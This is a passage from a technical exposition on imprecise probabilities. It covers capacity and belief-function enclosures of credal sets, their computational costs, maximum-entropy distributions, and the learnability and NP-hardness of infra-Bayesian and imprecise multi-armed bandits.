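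Distances based on total variation work less well. One version counts only the largest gap over all events. The smaller gaps can then be wider than necessary, so a dominated enclosure may tie for best. A second version counts only the gaps on single outcomes. Even complete ignorance is then a perfect fit for the coins, because every outcome has lower probability 0. A third version uses the greatest distance between a member of K and a member of the core of Q. For the coins, this distance is 1 for every Q, because K already contains two distributions with no outcome in common.

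The convex hull of the *Weber set*, the set of distributions that Shapley's orderings produce, always contains the core, so the lower probabilities over this hull are a candidate for the enclosing capacity. With four outcomes they are always 2-monotone, though another enclosure may dominate them, and with five they can fail to be 2-monotone. In the example with three spanning distributions, they are 0.1 lower for each of five pairs, for a total loss of 0.5. For the coins, they give every pair the value 0, for a total loss of 2, twice the minimum.

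In some narrower families, there is no choice to make. If we keep only the lower and upper probability of each outcome, there is exactly one undominated enclosure, and we can find it without optimisation. For the coins, its constraint is that no outcome has probability above 1/2, and the Weber set gives the same constraint. The best contamination set is also unique, but it exists only if at least one outcome has positive lower probability, so there is none for the coins.

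### Masses on small sets

A belief function is easier to interpret than a general 2-monotone capacity, because its masses are a prior over sharp hypotheses. In *Outer approximating coherent lower probabilities with belief functions*, Montes, Miranda and Vicig find belief functions that enclose a given set of probabilities by requiring every mass to be non-negative, instead of imposing the constraints for 2-monotonicity. With 20 outcomes, this reduces the number of constraints from about 51 million to about 2.1 million.

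Belief functions often fit worse than 2-monotone capacities. The capacity that is 0 on each of three points and 1/2 on each pair is already 2-monotone, so a 2-monotone approximation can match it exactly. But the masses of a belief function can't add up to more than 1, so a belief function that approximates this capacity from below must lower the values of the three pairs by at least 1/2 in total. Belief functions also lack some convenient properties. In one of the paper's examples, an undominated belief function reduces the lower probability of a single outcome from 0.1 to 0, and in another, the average of two undominated belief functions is dominated.

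A capacity is *k-additive* if it has no mass on sets of more than k points and some mass on a set of exactly k. With 20 outcomes and k = 2, there are at most 210 nonzero masses, so a worst-case expectation is a sum of at most 210 terms. *Dominance of capacities by k-additive belief functions* (Miranda, Grabisch and Gil, 2006) describes the k-additive belief functions that lie above a given capacity. This is useful when someone's answers give only lower bounds on an unknown capacity, because the candidates are then the functions above those bounds. An agent that wants to keep its guarantees needs approximations that lie below its capacity instead.

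An enclosure may need to put mass on large sets, as the following argument, derived here, shows. If it only puts mass on sets of at most k outcomes, the plausibilities of the single outcomes add up to Σ |A| m(A), which is at most k. Each plausibility is at least the outcome's upper probability, so the upper probabilities can't add up to more than k. For the coins they add up to 2, and pairs are just enough. For 10% contamination on 20 outcomes they add up to 2.9, so pairs can't work. Small sets may fail even when the sum is small. If no outcome out of 20 can have probability above 1/10, every event with ten outcomes or fewer has lower probability 0, so an enclosure can only put mass on sets of at least eleven outcomes.

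A simple fix is to also allow mass on the whole space. Then an enclosure always exists. Contamination sets need no approximation, since all their mass is on single points and the whole space.

This form also makes the linear programme much smaller if the agent stores K as a list of corners, as the infra-Bayesian implementation by Aryal and colleagues does for infradistributions. The core of a belief function consists of all the ways of sharing out its masses, so we can drop the constraints on events and add variables that describe one such sharing for each corner. With 20 outcomes, ten corners, and mass allowed on points, pairs and the whole space, the programme has about 4,400 variables and 2,300 equations. Minimising the total gap is the same as maximising Σ m(A)/2^|A|, so the objective is also easy to write down.

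### What an enclosure costs

An agent that only wants a safe value for one gamble doesn't need an enclosure. Since Q ≤ v, the Choquet integral of Q is at most that of v, which is at most h, so sorting with the original v is at least as accurate as sorting with any enclosure. But the Choquet integral of v isn't concave, so an agent that used it to choose a portfolio could be penalised for hedging. An enclosure restores concavity, which provides the worst-case distributions and slopes that an agent can use to improve a gamble step by step.

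The cost of the enclosure depends on the gap between h and the Choquet integral of Q, which may differ between actions. Suppose action a has the highest value under Q, while a* has the highest value under h. Each action's value under h is its value under Q plus its gap, and a does at least as well as a* under Q. It follows that

loss in guaranteed value ≤ gap of a* − gap of a.

If every action has the same gap, the agent loses nothing. Now suppose the agent chooses between a sure 0.51 and a payoff equal to the number of heads in the two tosses. The second option is worth at most 1/2 under every enclosure, so the agent takes the sure payoff and gives up 0.49 of guaranteed value, close to the bound of 0.5 for α = 0 or α = 1/4.

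The agent can often notice such cases. The expected value of a gamble under any single member of K is an upper bound on h, and the enclosure's value is a lower bound. For the number of heads, the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is 1/2. The agent has to solve the exact linear program only for actions whose upper bound is above the highest lower bound of any action.

Choosing a different undominated enclosure doesn't always prevent mistakes. Miranda and colleagues give a credal set on four outcomes where the events {1, 2}, {1, 4} and {3, 4} have lower probabilities 0.05, 0.04 and 0.035. Every undominated enclosure assigns them 0.05 − α, 0.01 + α and 0.035, for some α between 0 and 0.03. Keeping the first two in order requires α ≤ 0.02, but keeping the last two in order requires α ≥ 0.025. The enclosure with α = 0.03 has the smallest total loss. An agent who uses it to choose a ticket on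 one of these events picks {1, 4} instead of {1, 2}, though the original lower probability of {1, 4} is only 0.01 less.

Gaps can add up over several stages. If the agent encloses the credal set at each stage of a plan, the total gap is at most the sum of the largest gaps at each stage, because a crisp infradistribution never magnifies an error in its payoffs. Ten stages with gaps of up to 0.05 each could therefore lower the plan's value by as much as 0.5.

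The enclosure's value may stop being a lower bound after an infra-Bayesian update, because the update divides by a value that the enclosure may also have lowered. In the example with three spanning distributions, outcome 1 has lower probability 0.1 and {1, 4} has lower probability 0.6, but the linear programme lowers the value for {1, 4} to 0.5. After the agent observes {1, 4} with g = 0, a ticket on outcome 1 is worth 1/6 under h but 1/5 under the enclosure, which is too high for a lower bound. The value of the whole plan, before the agent subtracts and divides, is still a lower bound. Generalised Bayes doesn't have this problem, since conditioning every member of a larger set can't raise the minimum.

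## What the shortcuts save, and where hardness returns

A computer solves a linear programme with a few dozen variables and constraints almost instantly, so how much an agent gains from sorting or masses depends on how else it could store the same credal set. The table compares six ways to store a set of distributions on n outcomes.

| Representation | Numbers to store | Work for one lower expectation |
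|---|---|---|
| List of V corners | nV | V expected values |
| k linear constraints | About nk | A linear programme in n variables |
| Table of a 2-monotone capacity | 2ⁿ | A sort and n lookups |
| Formula for a 2-monotone capacity | Often about n | A sort and n evaluations |
| Masses on F focal sets | F, plus a description of each set | F minima |
| ε-contamination of P | n + 1 | One expected value and one minimum |

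A full table of v is rarely practical, since 30 outcomes require more than a billion entries. Vu and colleagues instead assume an *oracle*, a routine that returns v(A) for any event A. The simplest oracle is a formula. A short list of masses also works, because v(A) is the sum of the masses of A's subsets.

### The same set in different forms

Suppose 30 outcomes are split into ten groups of three, each group has probability exactly 1/10, and we know nothing about how the outcomes in a group share it. This is an equal mixture of ten sharp infradistributions, with a mass of 1/10 on each group, so the lower expectation of a gamble is the average of its minimums over the ten groups. Each corner of the credal set puts 1/10 on one outcome from every group. Because the groups don't overlap, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different corners with 30 probabilities each, or nearly 1.8 million numbers. An agent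 that uses this list computes 59,049 expected values to find the lower expectation, which it could get from the masses with 20 comparisons and an average.

This set also has a short list of linear constraints, with ten equations and 30 inequalities. The list is much longer for an agent who values a gamble by the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from the uniform distribution on 20 outcomes. Both draws land in an event A with probability (|A|/20)², and the agent's value is the Choquet integral of this capacity. From the highest payoff to the lowest, the outcomes get weights 1/400, 3/400, 5/400, up to 39/400. Every ordering of the outcomes gives a different corner, and no event's constraint follows from the others. But the capacity has only 210 nonzero masses, 1/400 on each outcome and 1/200 on each pair.

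| Credal set | Corners | Linear constraints | Non-zero masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of three | 59,049 | 40 | 10 |
| Worse of two draws, 20 outcomes | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,575 | 210 |
| No outcome above 1/10, 20 outcomes | 184,756 | 41 | 431,910 |
| Mixtures of two typical distributions on 20 outcomes | 2 | 21 | None reproduce it |

The capacities of the first three sets have one-line formulas, so sorting is fast for all three. The last set has no such formula and doesn't need one, because two expected values are enough.

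That last row follows from a test derived here. A credal set with two corners p and q is the core of a 2-monotone capacity only if p and q differ on exactly two outcomes. Suppose they differ on more. Then one of them, say q, gives less probability than p to at least two outcomes, a and b, so the event {a} is least likely under q. Consider the larger event made up of a and every outcome that has more probability under q than under p. The total gain of those added outcomes under q equals the total loss of a, b and any others, which is more than a alone loses, so the larger event is least likely under p. The two events are nested, but no single probability in the set minimises both, which rules out 2-monotonicity.

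### Tables, searches and combined evidence

On small spaces, an agent may want the full table of a belief function. Summing the masses of each event's subsets separately takes 3ⁿ additions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 outcomes. The fast Möbius transform starts with the table of masses and goes through the outcomes one at a time. For each outcome x and each event A containing x, it adds the entry for A∖{x} to the entry for A. After the last outcome, each entry is the total mass of its event's subsets. This takes n2ⁿ⁻¹ additions, or about 10.5 million for 20 outcomes. Running the same steps on the finished table, but subtracting instead of adding, recovers the masses.

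Tasks that require submodular minimisation, such as finding the bound that a distribution violates most, take longer. Vu and colleagues cite an algorithm by James Orlin that needs on the order of n⁵ oracle calls and n⁶ other steps. If we ignore constant factors, n⁵ drops below 2ⁿ, the number of events, at 23 outcomes, so on smaller spaces an agent may as well check every event. With 100 outcomes, the algorithm needs about ten billion calls, while there are about 10³⁰ events to check.

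Dempster's rule can be much harder to compute when many sources support overlapping sets of answers to one question. If n sources each concern a separate yes-or-no question, their combination can have 3ⁿ focal sets, as Cuzzolin shows, but each mass is a product of n known numbers, so there is no need to list them all.

To see why, let the outcomes be the edges of a graph. For each vertex, add a source with mass 1/2 on the set of edges that don't touch the vertex and 1/2 on the set of all edges. Dempster's rule intersects one set from each source, and here every combination has equal weight. Each combination selects the vertices whose sources contribute the first kind of set, and the intersection contains the edges that touch none of those vertices. It is empty exactly when the selected vertices touch every edge, which makes them a vertex cover, so the conflict is the fraction of vertex sets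 that are vertex covers. Counting vertex covers is #P-complete, so an efficient method for it would also count the solutions of any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Computing the rescaling factor in Dempster's rule is therefore hard in general, even when each source has only two focal sets.

Cuzzolin notes that simple pieces of evidence often combine in about n + 1 steps. This happens, for example, when each source supports a single outcome, because every intersection is then a single outcome, the whole space or empty. The agent can also use simulation, drawing a state for each source, discarding the draws that conflict, and counting how often the remaining set lies inside the event of interest. With 10,000 remaining draws, the standard error is at most 0.005. But in Zadeh's example of the two doctors, only one draw in 10,000 is kept.

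### The most even distribution in a core

An agent may want a single distribution to represent its credal set, or a single number for how uncertain it is. A common choice is the member with the highest entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x), for the distribution, and its entropy for the number. This member is the most even distribution that the bounds allow, and as a forecast it has the best worst-case expected score under the logarithmic scoring rule.

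For a 2-monotone v, an algorithm that Joaquín Abellán and Serafín Moral published in 2006 finds this distribution in rounds:

1. Find the event A with the highest value of v(A)/|A|, taking the largest such event if there is a tie.
2. Spread the probability v(A) evenly over A.
3. Remove A from the space, replace v(B) by v(A∪B) − v(A) for the events B that remain, and repeat.

In the murder example, the witness's testimony gives {Peter, John} a lower probability of 0.8. The ratio is 0.4 for this pair, 1/3 for all three suspects and lower for every other event. Peter and John therefore get 0.4 each, and Mary gets the remaining 0.2.

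Abellán and Moral called the problem difficult, mainly because of the first step. Vu and colleagues show that this step takes at most about n submodular minimisations, so the whole algorithm takes about n². They also give a method that needs only about n minimisations in total. It starts with the average probability per outcome, 1/3 in the example, and finds the event whose upper probability falls furthest below that average. Here the event is {Mary}, with an upper probability of 0.2. The method then handles Mary and the two men separately, and stops when it finds no further splits.

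The special classes are faster still. For a belief function, each minimisation becomes a maximum-flow problem on a network that links every outcome to the focal sets containing it. For a possibility measure, the whole computation takes time proportional to n once the outcomes are sorted by plausibility. If the capacity comes from lower and upper bounds on single outcomes, it is enough to find the level x that makes the probabilities sum to 1 when each outcome gets x, or its nearest bound if x is outside its range. With ten million outcomes, this took about 0.3 seconds on a laptop, compared with 13 to 25 seconds for an earlier algorithm.

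For large spaces and general 2-monotone capacities, Vu and colleagues recommend approximating the maximum entropy with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, the algorithm sorts the outcomes by their current probability, finds the corner of the core that most favours the improbable ones, and moves part of the way towards it. Each step also gives an upper bound on the maximum entropy, so the user knows how large the remaining error can be. With v(A) = P(A)² and 20,000 outcomes, the algorithm got within 0.1% in about four seconds, nearly all of which it spent finding a starting point that gave every outcome a positive probability. Smoothing the entropy slightly removes the need for such a starting point, and the algorithm then handled 500,000 outcomes in about six seconds.

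### A working agent that stores corners

The infra-Bayesian program by Aryal and colleagues stores extremal minimal points instead of capacities. When the agent observes an event, and g is the payoff on the ruled-out branches, each point changes as follows before the program rescales the set:

(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to the event, b + the integral of g against λμ outside the event).

This map is linear, so the update adds no new corners. For an arm whose reward is 0 or 1, the program also stores only three things for each measure: the number of pulls, the number of pulls that gave 1, and a weighted list of possible reward probabilities. With a single minimal point, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

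In the first test with real ambiguity, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round, and an adversary may choose them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is highest, at 0.3 per round, when the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per round.

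The classical agents in this test were certain of one corner of the range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here and keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 has given higher rewards for a long time, because past rewards don't limit what an adversary can do next.

In this test, the agent could store masses instead of a list of corners. Arm 1 has mass 0.3 on "reward", 0.3 on "no reward" and 0.4 on "either". With k arms, the agent would store k such triples, whereas the box of possible reward probabilities has 2ᵏ corners.

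In the second test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm is a trap that on rare occasions gives a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary prior probabilities for which arm is which, but none for whether the world is risky. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the trap goes off on 1% of pulls, so that each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret on average.

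| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and chooses the best action under it, hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

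When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent works out which arm gives the higher reward and then avoids it, because that arm would be the trap if the world were risky. This lowers the reward by 0.4 per pull in a safe world and raises it by 9.6 in a risky one, so it raises the average reward only if more than 4% of worlds are risky. Someone who knows that the share of risky worlds is far below 4% should use that knowledge as a prior.

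A capacity would help less here. Before the first pull, the safe and risky hypotheses differ only in how they divide probability between the rewards 0 and −1000, so for one pull they form a belief function. Over two pulls of the same arm they differ on many sequences, so by the test for two corners no 2-monotone capacity reproduces the set. The set is easy to store directly, however, because it has only two corners.

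The list of combined corners becomes long when the agent mixes many hypotheses, but the agent can avoid making this list without using a capacity. It can keep the original hypotheses separate, evaluate each one by whatever method suits it, and average the results.

None of these methods shortens the search for a good policy. The program evaluates every policy in a finite grid. This works for two arms, but a fine grid over many dimensions has far too many points.

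### Bandits with partly specified hypotheses

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies how fast an agent can learn when it has infinitely many arms. In each round, the agent picks an arm x, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for x, and the agent sees an outcome y drawn from it. The reward is a known function of x and y. The regret after T rounds is TV* minus the agent's expected total reward, where V* is the highest lower expectation of the reward that any arm has under the true hypothesis.

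The hypotheses are mean constraints, which are linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The expected number of trips on one road is an unknown constant, and so is the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights, so the hypothesis does not constrain it.

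Such hypotheses are generally not cores of capacities. The two classes overlap somewhat when the outcomes form a finite set, because the expected outcome is then the list of probabilities. A hypothesis that fixes the probabilities of disjoint events, as in Ellsberg's urn or the ten groups of three, is a belief function, but one that fixes the probabilities of overlapping events may not even be 2-monotone, as in the example of two fair coins with an unknown connection. Conversely, contamination sets and most other cores come from inequalities, which Kosoy's assumptions exclude.

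Kosoy excludes inequalities because they can make learning very slow. Suppose the outcome is a point in a ball in D dimensions, an arm is a direction, and the reward is high if the outcome lies in that direction. The hypothesis is only that the outcome can't lie too far along some unknown direction u. The best arm is the one opposite u. If the agent picks an arm more than 60° away from it, the adversary can give the lowest possible reward, and the agent learns only that u isn't within 60° of the outcome it saw. When D is large, each failure rules out a tiny share of the possible directions. Kosoy proves that for equations that come close to this case, the regret can grow at least as fast as T^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), which is nearly linear in T for large D.

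When the equations avoid this case, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. It keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses and plays the best arm under the most optimistic one until the average outcome narrows the set. Appel and Kosoy (2025) extend the regret bounds to problems with more structure. Both results concern how many rounds an agent needs, not how much computation each round takes.

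### A fast learner when everything is round

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give a polynomial-time learner with regret of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the arms and the outcomes each form a Euclidean ball and that the reward is linear. As in Kosoy's work, the constraints must not be too nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes.

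Under the true hypothesis, every arm x and permitted mean outcome y satisfy the same linear equations, so the vectors (1, x, y) all lie in one fixed subspace. The learner records what it knows about the subspace as an ellipsoid, which it stretches towards the combinations it has seen. Let d(x, y) measure how far (1, x, y) is from the centre relative to the size of the ellipsoid in that direction. The score of an arm is the minimum over all outcomes y of

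reward(x, y) + λ d(x, y).

A bad outcome therefore lowers an arm's score less if the learner has seen nothing like it. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and keeps track of the average outcome ȳ. After n rounds with the same arm, it checks whether n·d(x, ȳ) has reached 1. If so, it stretches the ellipsoid towards (1, x, ȳ) and chooses a new arm.

Each stretch at least doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, so the learner changes arms only about log T times. Playing one arm for n rounds adds at most about λ + n/λ to the regret. With λ = √T, the total is of order √T. No learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak's first learner had regret of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, that reduces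 the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The learner still has to find the arm with the highest score, where each arm's score is a minimum over outcomes. By convex duality, this minimum equals a maximum over additional variables, so the learner has only one maximisation to solve. That problem isn't convex, but it has only six quadratic constraints, and an algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time when the number of constraints is fixed.

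### Hard planning with easy worst cases

The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a probability simplex instead of a ball, as they do whenever there are finitely many outcomes without further structure. Kosoy and Pathak prove this using maximum cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two sets so that as many edges as possible run between them.

Give every edge an arbitrary direction. An arm x assigns a number to each edge, and the squares of these numbers add up to at most 1. For each vertex i, let tᵢ be the sum of x over the edges into i, minus the sum over the edges out of i, multiplied by a small constant γ. There are two outcomes for each vertex, i⁺ and i⁻, and one blank outcome. The hypothesis says that the probability of i⁺ minus the probability of i⁻ is tᵢ. The reward is 0 for the blank outcome and 1 for all others. (With one vertex and t = 0, this is the earlier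 constraint that a quantity in {1, 2, 3} has mean 2, with the blank outcome in the middle.)

The worst case for an arm is easy to find. For each vertex i, the adversary has to put probability |tᵢ| on one of the vertex's two outcomes. It can put all the remaining probability on the blank, so the arm's worst-case value is Σ|tᵢ|.

To find the best arm, we can write Σ|tᵢ| as the largest value of Σσᵢtᵢ over all choices of signs σᵢ = ±1. A choice of signs divides the vertices into two sides. In Σσᵢtᵢ, the number that x assigns to an edge is multiplied by ±2γ if the edge runs between the sides and by 0 otherwise. If c edges run between the sides, the best x has entries of equal size on those edges and 0 elsewhere, which gives 2γ√c. The best arm therefore has value 2γ√c, where c is now the number of edges in the largest cut, meaning the most that can run between two sides. For a triangle, c is 2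 and γ is 1/18, so the best arm has value about 0.157. Since c is a whole number, a good enough approximation to the best value determines c exactly.

This proves that planning is hard even if the agent knows the true hypothesis. Learning is at least as hard, because we can use a learner to plan. We simulate the learner and answer each arm it plays with that arm's worst case. If its regret is low, most of the arms it plays are nearly optimal, so one picked at random probably is too. An efficient learner for the simplex would therefore give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm.

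Finding the best arm is just as hard when each arm has a contamination set instead of mean constraints. In this variant, derived here, outcome i⁺ has probability at least tᵢ if tᵢ is positive, i⁻ has probability at least −tᵢ if tᵢ is negative, and the remaining probability can go anywhere. The adversary again puts the remainder on the blank, so every arm has the same value as before. Of all the representations compared above, contamination sets need the least computation for lower expectations, but this doesn't help, because the hard part is maximising over arms.

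The shape of the set of arms matters in a similar way. If the outcomes form a ball and the arms form a simplex, the agent needs to consider only the few corners of the simplex, and a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits then has regret of order √T. A cube also has few faces, 2n in n dimensions, but 2ⁿ corners. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which the best corner again gives the largest cut, so planning over a general polytope of arms is NP-hard. Planning is also NP-hard when the outcomes and the arms both form balls, if the coefficients of the outcome in the constraints can depend on the arm.

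### Hard learning with easy planning

Kosoy and Pathak show that a fast planner isn't enough to make learning fast. Their example uses cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all connected to each other. The hypothesis is a hidden set U of k vertices. Each outcome assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of vertices, and the hypothesis guarantees that all pairs inside U get 1. The agent names a set of k vertices and earns the average of the numbers on its pairs. An agent that knows U names U and earns 1.

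Suppose the adversary takes a graph that contains a clique of size k and shows it in every round, with 1 for each edge and 0 for each missing edge. Every clique of size k is a possible U, so an agent with low regret has to earn close to 1 on average. It can earn exactly 1 only by naming a clique, and finding one is NP-hard. Later rounds provide no new information, because the agent saw the whole graph in the first.

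Each hypothesis here is a sharp infradistribution, apart from some auxiliary coordinates that fit the example into Kosoy's framework but don't affect the reward. Each hypothesis's lower expectation is a single minimum, and its best action is obvious, but the class is still hard to learn. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether adding some natural set of oracles to a planning oracle would guarantee an efficient learner.
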